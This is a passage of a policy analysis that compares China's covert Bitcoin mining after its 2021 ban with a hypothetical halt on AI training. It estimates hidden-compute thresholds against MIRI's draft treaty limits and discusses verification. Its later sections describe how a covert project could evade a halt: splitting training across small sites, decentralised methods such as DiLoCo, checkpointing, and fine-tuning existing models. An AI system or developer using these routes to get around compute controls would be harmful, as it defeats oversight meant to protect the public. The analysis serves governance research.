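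The administration reported that 8.6 per cent of solar output and 9.1 per cent of wind output went unused nationwide in the first half of 2026. Howe and Varadhan (2026) compare these figures with a much higher estimate of 26.1 per cent from two research groups, Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. The groups adjust for the weather and include losses that the official count omits. They estimate that 360 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) went unused in the six months, 49 per cent more than a year earlier. Almost half of the increase was in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Qinghai and Gansu, according to oEnergetice.cz's *Renewable curtailment*.

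At 2.3 gigawatts, the middle estimate, China's mines would use about 10 terawatt-hours in six months, less than 3 per cent of that surplus. Even at the official rates, roughly 100 terawatt-hours would go unused.

Solar farms, however, have surplus power around midday and none at night, while a mining machine loses value whether it is running or not. On the June 2026 figures, a one-megawatt mine earned $1,385 a day before power costs. It would earn $346 if it ran on free power for six hours a day, and would keep $905 if it ran around the clock on power bought at two cents per kilowatt-hour. A miner would therefore pay for steady power rather than take free power for a quarter of the day, unless the machines were so old and cheap that leaving them idle cost little. Small dams in the wet season suit mining better than solar farms do, because they can run day and night.

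A generator with power it can't otherwise sell gains from any price above its running costs. An 8-megawatt dam that sold all its output to a mine at two cents per kilowatt-hour would take in about $800,000 over a seven-month wet season. At the same price, all of China's mines would pay about $400 million a year for electricity. That is a small sum for China, but much of it would go to plants in poor and remote places with few other customers.

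Owners of underused data centres also have a reason to accept miners, because almost any rent helps to recover the money already spent on the halls. Blockhead reported that the resurgence was concentrated in energy-rich provinces, where miners can find both spare halls and cheap power.

### What local governments want, and what Beijing wants

Before the ban, local governments could expect taxes, jobs and economic growth from a mine. A covert mine pays no tax as a mining business and employs few people, so a county now gains mainly through the power company and the landlord.

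But local governments in western China also need investors to keep building wind and solar farms. Howe and Varadhan reported that new solar installations in China fell by 66 per cent in 2026, partly because of curtailment and partly because the government had ended guaranteed prices for renewable power. If officials shut down a Bitcoin mine that is a wind farm's only extra customer, they make the next project a little harder to finance.

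The central government has different priorities. It objects to mining partly because bitcoin lets people move wealth past China's capital controls, and using cheap or wasted electricity doesn't address that objection. It was also concerned about energy. Fortune's *What helped spur China’s crypto crackdown?* (2021) reported that Beijing had acted in part because demand from mines was encouraging illicit coal extraction, which endangered lives and undermined Xi Jinping's environmental goals.

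There is some evidence that the ban helped with the energy goal. In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) compared electricity use in the four main mining provinces with use in other provinces, before and after May 2021. They estimate that the ban cut use in the four mining provinces by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 0.59 per cent of China's total.

That saving averages about 6.4 gigawatts, which is suspiciously large. China's entire Bitcoin fleet would have drawn about 3.5 gigawatts in May 2021 at 50 joules per terahash, and a good part of it was running again by September. Older, less efficient machines and mines for other currencies could explain some of the difference. Some of the saving may also be unrelated to mining, although the economists controlled for Covid restrictions and warnings about energy use.

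Those warnings came from a system called dual control, under which Beijing sets each province targets for total energy use and for energy used per unit of economic output. On 3 June 2021 the NDRC gave nine provinces, including Xinjiang, Yunnan and Jiangsu, its most serious warning. A mine on the public grid counts against these targets and adds little to output, so a province has a selfish reason to close it. A mine powered by an unrecorded dam does not show up in the figures. The targets could therefore lead officials to close mines on the grid while leaving off-grid ones alone.

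### Orders from the centre, reports from below

Beijing set the policy in 2021 and left provinces, cities and counties to carry it out. At a press conference on 16 November that year, the NDRC called on provinces to "take responsibility" for their jurisdictions, according to Cryptonewz's *China’s NDRC to Consider Punitive Electricity Prices for Crypto Mines* (2021).

Those who know most about a mine have the least reason to report it. A county that reports an illegal mine loses the income from it and admits that it had overlooked the mine until then. If the county reports nothing, it keeps the income and its record looks clean. The central government can threaten punishment, but the threat is effective only if it can find unreported mines some other way.

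Inner Mongolia published measures four days after the State Council committee's statement of 21 May, while Sichuan took four weeks. Sichuan was the only one of the four mining provinces where George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use. They suggest that miners there may have continued secretly at small dams, and that the provincial government was more lenient at first.

Neither explanation fits well. If miners had moved from the grid to unrecorded dams, Sichuan's recorded consumption should have fallen, unless much of the mining already used unrecorded power before the ban. A delay of a few weeks cannot explain an average over more than two years. Sichuan's result may be due to growth in other industries, and it is weak evidence that officials there protected miners.

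The NDRC tried to change the incentives. It made the ban on new mines a criterion for judging local governments, and at the November press conference it addressed electricity prices and state-owned bodies. Spokeswoman Meng Wei said the agency would consider punitive tariffs for miners paying household rates, as Ouyang reported. These rates are lower than business rates in China, so miners in flats or farmhouses were getting power at a price meant for families. Meng also said eliminating Bitcoin mining in particular would be a priority, according to Caixin's *China Sketches Out Next Phase in Crypto Mining Crackdown* (2021).

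Higher electricity prices are a poor remedy for under-reporting. The power company can apply a special tariff only after somebody has identified the customer as a miner, and it often stands to lose from that identification. BNN Bloomberg (2021) also reported that coal prices had collapsed since the autumn, which made it less clear how punitive rates would affect a miner's costs.

The campaign against mining at state-owned bodies was more likely to succeed. An entity caught mining could face punitive electricity charges, Forkast reported, and its staff were subject to Party and workplace discipline even though mining was not a crime. These mines also had few defenders. An employee who plugs a machine into a school's or ministry's supply keeps the coins and leaves the employer with the bill, so the county loses no revenue when the machine is removed.

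The campaign's published results mostly concern this kind of mining, including the surprise visits in Zhejiang that ended with 48 people punished. Many of China's power producers are also state-owned, and a dam or wind farm that supplies a mine adds far more to the national total than a machine in an office. The campaign could have covered these producers, but the known cases give no sign that it did on any scale.

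### The Xiao Yi case

Xiao became Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, in 2015. (A larger and better-known Fuzhou is the capital of Fujian.) In China a city's Party chief outranks its mayor. Xiao wanted Fuzhou to have a digital economy, and he found a partner in Lin Qingxing, whose company ran data centres there.

According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), the two men travelled to Germany after the price of bitcoin soared in December 2017. They signed a deal with Genesis Mining, then one of the largest mining companies, for more than $1.6 billion of "supercomputing" centres in Fuzhou. The city's announcement did not mention mining. Under the deal, the city would provide land, resources and political support, Lin's company would build and run the sites, and Genesis would supply the machines.

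In 2018 the central government asked local governments to help mining companies leave the business and forbade new projects under any guise, but Xiao kept supporting the company. Yang (2023), in *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary*, reports that the company ran about 160,000 machines and used about 10 per cent of Fuzhou's electricity between 2017 and 2020. Xiao told departments to make up statistics and change how they classified the company's power use. He also got the company more than 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) in subsidies, loans, guarantees and other support.

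State television said the company was to "put up a performance" when officials from elsewhere came to inspect (Shen, 2023, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*). These details come from a television series that the Party's anti-corruption commission made with the state broadcaster. It aired before the verdict, and Xiao and Lin both appeared in it while in custody or under investigation. The exact figures deserve some caution because the commission had an incentive to make the affair look as bad as possible.

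The scale is still plausible. Genesis later sued in a Fuzhou court for the return of 60,580 Antminer S9s, a common Bitcoin machine at the time, and 560,000 graphics cards. An S9 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so the Bitcoin machines alone would have needed about 80 megawatts. The power company could not have missed a load that large, but Xiao's subordinates didn't need to hide it because they controlled how the city recorded it.

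Much of this came out through a business dispute. In September 2018 Lin's company stopped paying Genesis and kept the mining income for itself. People familiar with the case told The Block that the lawsuit moved slowly until Genesis involved the German embassy, because the local government was protecting Lin. China's Supreme Court eventually ordered the return of nearly half a million graphics cards. The Block suggested that a Chinese customer might not have got so far, and the attention alerted higher officials to the mining in Fuzhou.

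Investigators opened a case against Xiao in May 2021, the same month as the crackdown. The Party expelled him that November, in what Wang's *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption* describes as the first expulsion over alleged corruption linked to mining. A court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison in August 2023.

Xiao received the life sentence for bribery, although headlines tended to connect it with mining. Cao (2023), in *Former adviser jailed for bribery*, reports that he had accepted more than 125 million yuan since 2008, mainly in return for help with construction contracts, projects and promotions. He received six years for abuse of power, which covered his aid to virtual-currency companies, and the court merged the two sentences into a single life term. Rumours that Lin had paid him 8,000 bitcoin circulated in the Chinese crypto press, but The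 Block could not verify them.

The court found that Xiao supported these companies from 2017 to 2021, and he was under investigation by the end of May 2021. Almost all of his support therefore came before the ban, though it violated the 2018 instruction. The case is good evidence that a city government could hide a very large mine from Beijing for about three years by falsifying its records. It is not evidence that anyone has done so since, and what happened to Xiao may deter other officials from trying.

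### Can't find them, won't report them, or doesn't mind?

The three common explanations for why mining persists are that the state can't find the remaining mines, that local officials are shielding them, and that Beijing has decided a low level of mining is acceptable. All three could be true of different mines, but they lead to different expectations.

| Evidence | The state cannot find them | Local officials shield them | Beijing accepts a low level |
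|---|---|---|---|
| Mines that survive | Small, off-grid, well disguised | Some large and easy to notice | Any that stay discreet |
| Surprise visits by outsiders | Find little more than local searches do | Find many mines that locals left out | Rarely happen |
| After a mine is discovered | It closes for good | It reopens when the inspectors leave | It closes only if it has drawn attention |
| Officials in places with large mines | Seldom punished | Sometimes punished | Seldom punished |

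Some mines must have survived because the authorities did not know about them. The 2021 scans were bad at finding miners who used private relays or off-grid power. This explanation is less convincing for Xinjiang, where sites can be large and somebody has to supply each of them with megawatts of electricity. If inspectors can find such mines within days of deciding to look, they probably lacked the will to find them earlier.

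In TheEnergyMag's account of the December 2025 inspections, the authorities had left mines in remote parts of Xinjiang alone as long as the operators kept a low profile. Then some operators boasted about their mines on Chinese social media, which may have triggered the inspections.

The account makes sense, but a trade newsletter inferred it and named no official or miner as a source. The account also does not show who tolerated the mining. The same quiet period would have occurred whether a county government knew about a mine, a regional government preferred not to ask, or a ministry in Beijing had more urgent priorities.

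The motive is just as unclear in the case of Ben, the Sichuan miner whose local government phoned the power plant instead of sending an inspector. The officials may have been protecting the plant or just doing the least that would satisfy the province.

Beijing's statements suggest that it has not accepted a low level of mining. It would hardly have needed to ban sales of mining machines in Notice No. 42 if it were content with the situation. But issuing a notice takes little effort, and the NDRC decided in 2021 to target industrial-scale mines before small private ones, which shows that it was prepared to leave some for later.

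There is little evidence that officials have kept closing mines in 2026. The main source, Philpot, attributed a decline to enforcement in Xinjiang but described no specific raid, and low mining income could also explain the decline.

Local reluctance to investigate mining, with occasional pressure from higher authorities, best fits this record. It explains why large mines could return to Xinjiang and why publicity was dangerous for them, without assuming a secret decision in Beijing. This conclusion is tentative because much of the evidence comes from miners and people who do business with them.

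The central government could fairly easily get better evidence. It could send inspectors from another province on surprise visits to randomly chosen sites, then compare their findings with the local government's reports. If they found few unreported mines, either there would be much less covert mining than Luxor's estimate suggests, or the mines would be too well hidden for even outside inspectors to find. If they found many on ordinary metered connections, local officials must have been ignoring them. A second visit some months later would show whether the mines had reopened. Outsiders could also learn something from court and disciplinary records if these named officials who had protected a mine after September 2021.

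One would need to know what the central government does with the reports it already has to judge whether it tolerates mining. Internal targets that allowed some mining would be strong evidence, as would repeated warnings from a telecoms company that officials did not act on. Silence alone would not be strong evidence, because a ministry may lack staff or have other priorities without having decided anything about Bitcoin.

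### Arguments for relaxing the ban

Some people in the industry think the government should, or will, relax the ban. Liu Honglin, founder of the Man Kun law firm, told Reuters that he expected policies against mining to loosen gradually "because you simply cannot stop such activities completely" (Reuters, via LexisNexis, 2025). According to the same report, China had been considering yuan-backed stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of its currency.

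The economic argument for mining is that it can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* that China's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 as more wind and solar power went unused and power stations burned more coal and gas. A legal mine beside a wind farm could buy some of that unused power and help to pay for the farm. Ethan Vera of Luxor says that mines in general can also switch off instantly when the grid is short of electricity. Luxor sells services to miners, so it would benefit if more people accepted this argument.

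George and colleagues found that after the 2021 ban, fossil-fuel generation in each mining province fell by an average of 953 gigawatt-hours a month, while wind and solar output did not measurably change and hydropower generation rose. This suggests that fossil fuels had been supplying the extra electricity for mining, even in provinces with plenty of clean power. Fossil-fuel generation also fell in Yunnan, which gets more than 80 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources.

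The mining provinces also sent 14 per cent more electricity to the rest of the country after the ban. Much of the increase came from Sichuan and Yunnan, where two large dams had just started operating, so the miners' departure was only part of the reason. Still, the increase shows that generators can sometimes sell surplus power elsewhere if there are lines to carry it.

These results are for 2018 to 2023, and the surplus has grown much larger since. In a region that leaves a third of its solar power unused, a mine that ran only at midday would not increase coal use, but it would make much less money than one that ran around the clock. A licence could require the mine to stop when the surplus ended, but someone would have to check that it did, and the local government would again have a reason not to check carefully.

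Mining also competes with other uses for the same power. IntelliNews' *China’s clean-energy boom runs into the limits of its power grid* (2026) reported that investors are turning to solar farms with batteries, which can sell midday power in the evening. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected more broadly that there is very little evidence that mining on surplus renewables replaces fossil fuels, and that more machines mean more electronic waste. It cited Texas, where wind, solar and mining have all grown quickly without a corresponding fall in power from other sources.

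The best environmental argument for relaxing the ban is that bringing some mines back to use Chinese wind power that would otherwise go to waste might lower emissions overall. George and colleagues estimate that the miners' move to the United States, where old coal plants supplied much of the extra power, cancelled about a third of the ban's effect on electricity use and fossil generation, though about two-thirds of the effect remained.

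None of this addresses capital controls. Kazakhstan requires its miners to sell coins through the financial centre in its capital, which gives the state a record of their income. China could in principle license mines on similar terms, but so far it has not. Within three months of Liu's prediction, Beijing issued Notice No. 42, which made no exemption for surplus power.

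## How much hidden computing would defeat a halt to AI training?

A compute halt fails if somebody can secretly finish a forbidden training run. That depends on how many suitable chips they have, how well the chips work together and how long the operation goes unnoticed. The two measures used earlier for the mining ban, world share and the surviving fraction, don't show whether such a run is possible.

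A miner's income depends on its share of the world's mining power, but a training run needs the same amount of computing whatever anyone else does. If every other developer obeyed a halt, a covert project with a few hundred chips would account for 100 per cent of the world's AI training.

Even if a halt missed only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, that fraction could be enough for a large training run. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the world's AI chips had the combined power of about 15.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of that year. If a halt brought 99 per cent of that stock under control, the rest, equivalent to about 157,000 H100s, could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about three months. A much larger share of the hashrate, between a third and two-thirds,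 survived China's mining ban.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion of the total. They wrote this draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI far more capable than people.

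### From chips to a training run

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mainly while waiting for data from memory or other chips.

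A hidden site drawing 5 megawatts could run about 3,500 H100 chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling. Each chip can do 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site would do about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

Epoch AI puts GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 5-megawatt site could match that in less than six months. But it would need more than 11 years to match xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

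These results could easily be off by a factor of two. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use for training, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI calculates that 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. At that rate, 5 megawatts would yield 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4.

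### The limits in current halt proposals

MIRI's November 2025 draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility.

The table shows what it would take to complete runs of these sizes in 100 days, using the same assumptions as for the 5-megawatt site.

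| Run | FLOP | H100s needed | Power | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit for monitoring | 10²² | 3 | 4 kW | 0.00002% |
| MIRI's ban on further training | 10²³ | 29 | 41 kW | 0.0002% |
| MIRI's ban on new runs | 10²⁴ | 290 | 410 kW | 0.002% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,900 | 8.2 MW | 0.04% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | 205 MW | 0.9% |

The 5-megawatt site would exceed the 10²⁴ limit in less than nine days. A training run the size of GPT-4's would need about as much power as the smaller of the two Sichuan dams where Ben, the miner CNBC interviewed, kept his machines.

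MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the institute chose such low limits. MIRI would rather restrict what a model can do, but nobody can know that until the model exists. Nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous model would take either, so MIRI left a wide margin. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

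The cap of 16 chips is meant to make a forbidden training run impractically slow. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. Under the more cautious assumptions in the table, they would take five years. A run the size of Grok 4 would take them 1,000 years even at MIRI's faster rate.

Other proposals rely on a compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical size. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency agree on a limit with member states and lower it as algorithms improve.

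Training a model above MIRI's limit would break the agreement, but the model might not be dangerous. MIRI says today's leading models, some of which took hundreds of times more computing than the limit allows, are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. If models became dangerous only at Grok 4's scale, a covert project would need 500 times as many chips to train a dangerous model as to exceed the limit.

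### If China's hidden mines held AI chips

China's Bitcoin mines draw about 2.3 gigawatts, on the middle estimate given earlier. The same power could run about 1.6 million H100s, which would do 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, enough for 11 training runs the size of Grok 4. GB200s would about double that total.

This figure is an upper bound, because Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models. It assumes that a hidden electrical load of the same size powered AI chips instead, which would require about a tenth of all the AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

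Converting by cost gives a figure 15 times lower than converting by power, because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI values Bitcoin mining equipment and sites at $30 million per EH/s, based on one mining company's costs, so China's 115 EH/s would be worth about $3.5 billion. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, $3.5 billion would buy roughly 110,000 H100s, with nothing left for buildings. They could do 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about three-quarters of the computing used to train Grok 4.

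A single one-megawatt site, about the size at which Ben called a mine "sizable", would hold about 700 H100s and could do 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. It would exceed MIRI's limit without a connection to any other site.

### Chips, electricity and time

Mining machines were sold openly in 2021, but AI chips are much harder to get. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors. They add that China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips.

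A scarcity of AI chips limits a large diversion more than a small one. A covert project would have to divert only one in every 4,500 of the world's AI chips to fill the 5-megawatt site, and one in every 54,000 to get the 290 chips for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Electricity prices largely determine where miners work, but they would hardly affect a covert training project. At five US cents per kilowatt-hour, the 5-megawatt site would use about $600,000 of electricity in 100 days, while its chips would cost about $110 million at MIRI's price. China's national surcharge on mining would add less than $500,000. The operator could therefore pay full price for grid power in an industrial city and would not need a remote dam or wind farm.

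A miner earns money every day, while a training run is worth most when it is complete. If officials close a mine after 60 days, the miner keeps 60 days of income, but if they stop a 100-day training run at the same point and seize every copy of the partly trained model, the developer is left without a model.

This could make a training run spread over many sites risky. Suppose each of ten sites has a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 100 days. A miner with ten mines can expect to keep nine, but a developer who needs all ten sites has a 35 per cent chance of finishing a 100-day run, assuming that finding one site doesn't lead officials to the others.

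However, developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model. An operator who hears that inspectors are coming can switch off, wait and carry on from the last copy, as Ben did when he restarted his machines after a few days. If officials seize the chips but miss a copy stored elsewhere, they have only delayed the run, and the unfinished model may also be useful as it is.

### Training across distant sites

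Mining machines do not need to exchange data with each other, so a thousand small mines are as productive as one large one. In ordinary large-scale training, however, groups of chips each process part of the data and combine their corrections after every step. No group can continue until all have the same updated parameters. According to *Agora* (2026), such training normally requires fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator.

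Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training a large AI model across scattered computers that exchange data after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

Developers have found ways for sites to exchange much less data during training. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the overall change. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts traffic by a factor of 500, with a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send and keep training while it is in transit.

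*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test over the ordinary internet, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half of MIRI's limit. At most 20 participants contributed at a time, most of them with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

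Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging data, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model of 10 billion parameters, they were training 82.1 per cent of the time. These percentages are not the utilisation in the formula, because a chip that is training still runs below its top speed.

The finished model scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly better on a test of general knowledge and slightly worse on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that the two runs also differed in data and training methods, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the internet links reduced performance.

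*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that makes training less sensitive to interruptions. Eight groups of chips train separately and send their changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for groups that are slow or offline. A group that drops out can later get the current model and rejoin.

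In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a standard method. It used about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and models of up to 9 billion parameters did as well on tests as conventionally trained ones. It also worked with two generations of chips at once, and with extra chips that were available only part of the time. A covert project could therefore use mixed hardware at sites that sometimes shut down, as many hidden miners do.

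The earlier calculation for ten sites changes because each group holds a full copy of the model. If officials closed one site, the training run would lose about a tenth of its computing power but none of its progress.

Memory is another obstacle for small sites, because each normally has to hold the whole model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a method that reduces this burden. The paper reports results comparable to central training for a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 16 separate Nvidia L40S chips, which have much less memory than an H100.

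#### How much efficiency is lost?

Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that a training run split among eight sites needs 1.5 times the computing of a central run to get an equally good result. If the loss of efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times the computing of a central one. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups, but their test scores varied by up to a point between runs of the ordinary method, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

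By Epoch AI's rule, matching Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 740 one-megawatt sites, compared with 205 if splitting the run between sites caused no loss of efficiency. The 740 sites are about a third of the 2,300 one-megawatt mines needed to explain China's hashrate. The estimate is speculative because nobody has publicly trained a model of that size over ordinary internet links.

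A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is much closer to what developers have already done. It would take 37 groups of 16 H100s under the same rule, with each group within MIRI's cap. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for the general problem of a developer dividing computing into parts too small to attract regulation.

MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, so the 37 groups would still break the rules. It also counts them as one if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. The 20 participants in *Covenant-72B* would have stayed below that limit, since their connections totaled about 12 gigabits per second.

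Large companies connect their sites with dedicated fibre, which supports much bigger training runs. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, linked by 4,800 kilometres of cable, that would take at most 5 per cent longer than a run in one place. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. A covert project would find it hard to lay new cable on that scale unnoticed.

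The largest AI training runs over the ordinary internet in late 2025 were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest centralized runs. Epoch AI found that internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. It doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because small companies and volunteers will struggle to gather enough chips, but a government that had hidden chips from a halt would not have that problem.

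#### Improving a model that already exists

Some kinds of training are more like mining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Different machines can make the attempts independently, and if one goes offline, the run loses only that machine's attempts. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model in this way, the scattered machines making attempts used four times as much computing as those doing the training.

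A covert developer could also start from an existing model. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download many of them. Their draft therefore sets a lower limit for further training, which the 5-megawatt site would exceed in about 20 hours.

### The tolerable leak shrinks every year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. MIRI relies on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed falls about threefold a year, but MIRI says newer data suggest a "much faster" trend. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

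The next table shows how many H100s a covert project would need to train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 100 days. The middle column uses the threefold estimate. The other two columns are illustrative. One uses 1.5-fold, for a halt that also slows research, and the other uses tenfold, for one possible meaning of "much faster".

| Years from now | 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
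|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146,000 | 146,000 | 146,000 |
| 1 | 98,000 | 49,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 65,000 | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 43,000 | 5,400 | 150 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 600 | 1 or 2 |

At the rate of threefold a year, a training run that needs 205 megawatts today would need less than 8 megawatts after three years and less than 1 after five. It could then fit into one of the mines that Ben called sizable.

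Limits on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. MIRI's cap of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Their draft therefore restricts research on better training methods as well as chips, although they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

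### Is a partial halt still worth having?

The argument for a partial halt is that it slows everyone down. Even a project that escaped the halt would have far fewer chips than today's leading companies and would struggle to replace them. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink without new supply. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

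As a rough illustration, suppose a training run becomes dangerous at 100 times the size of Grok 4's, using 2025 methods. Without a halt, runs grow fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so developers would reach that point in less than two years. If a halt missed 1 per cent of the world's AI chips, a covert project using all of them would have to rely on better methods alone, which would take about four years at the threefold rate.

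China's mining ban achieved something even though mining continued, because each closed mine reduced electricity use and the flow of money abroad. A partial halt to AI training could still fail, because one successful run could be enough to create a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to do this even once, and point out that a few countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

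If danger began at 10²⁵ FLOP instead, a halt that missed 1 per cent of the chips would leave enough for a training run of that size every two days, so it would barely delay the danger. MIRI accepts some of this risk in its own proposal, calling its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with that much computing and the methods available when the halt begins.

The two positions differ mainly over how much computing a dangerous model would take, which nobody can yet measure. The pace of research matters under either view. In the example where a dangerous model takes 100 times as much computing as Grok 4, cutting the leak from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would delay the covert project by about two years, while slowing the improvement in methods from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would delay it by about seven.

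## What would verifying a halt need that the mining ban lacked?

When China banned Bitcoin mining, officials had no list of the country's mining machines, so they could not tell how many they had missed. The main public data on the mining that continued came from mining pools, some of which may have wanted to hide their Chinese customers. The data showed no mining in China in a month when many machines were probably running there. Beijing left much of the search to local governments, even though mines brought income to some of the areas those governments ran. Foreign inspectors had no right to search for mines.

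A halt to AI training would need a register of AI chips, started before the halt if possible, and evidence from sources besides the operators. The inspectors should gain nothing from a violation, and some should come from outside the country. Rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, but a United Nations advisory brief on verifying advanced AI warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight (United Nations, 2025).

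AI verification researchers seem not to have used the Chinese mining ban as evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, but mentions cryptocurrency mines only as buildings whose steady electricity use resembles a data centre's. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) uses the ban to argue that even a state with strong control over its economy struggles to enforce an outright prohibition, but it is about cryptocurrency and accepts the zero on the Cambridge map without question. The lessons for AI drawn here from the ban are therefore inferences that the verification literature has not tested.

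### A state policing itself and states checking each other

In 2021 the central government wanted the mines closed and could call on the police, a state-owned grid and three state-owned internet providers. Its main weakness was that local officials might not tell it what they knew. A government enforcing its own halt on AI companies would be in the same position, and could send inspectors from another province.

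If two states agree to a halt, either government may hide chips. The violator would then control the grid company's meter readings and the internet providers' traffic records, which Beijing used against miners. A national government could also give foreign inspectors false statistics, as Xiao Yi's departments in Fuzhou did to hide a mining company, but with far more resources.

Under an AI halt, a rival state would have a strong reason to look for violations and would earn nothing from them, whereas no foreign government had much reason to search for hidden Bitcoin mines in China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether states can agree at all may depend on how well they can check each other. Scher and colleagues made verification a key part of MIRI's draft treaty because they expect little trust between the parties.

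It therefore matters how much a method depends on the suspect's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods on this basis. Some, such as satellite imaging, need little or no access, and a government cannot easily stop a foreign satellite from passing overhead. Others, such as inspections, need the suspected state's approval, which it can refuse. A third group needs rules about the chips themselves.

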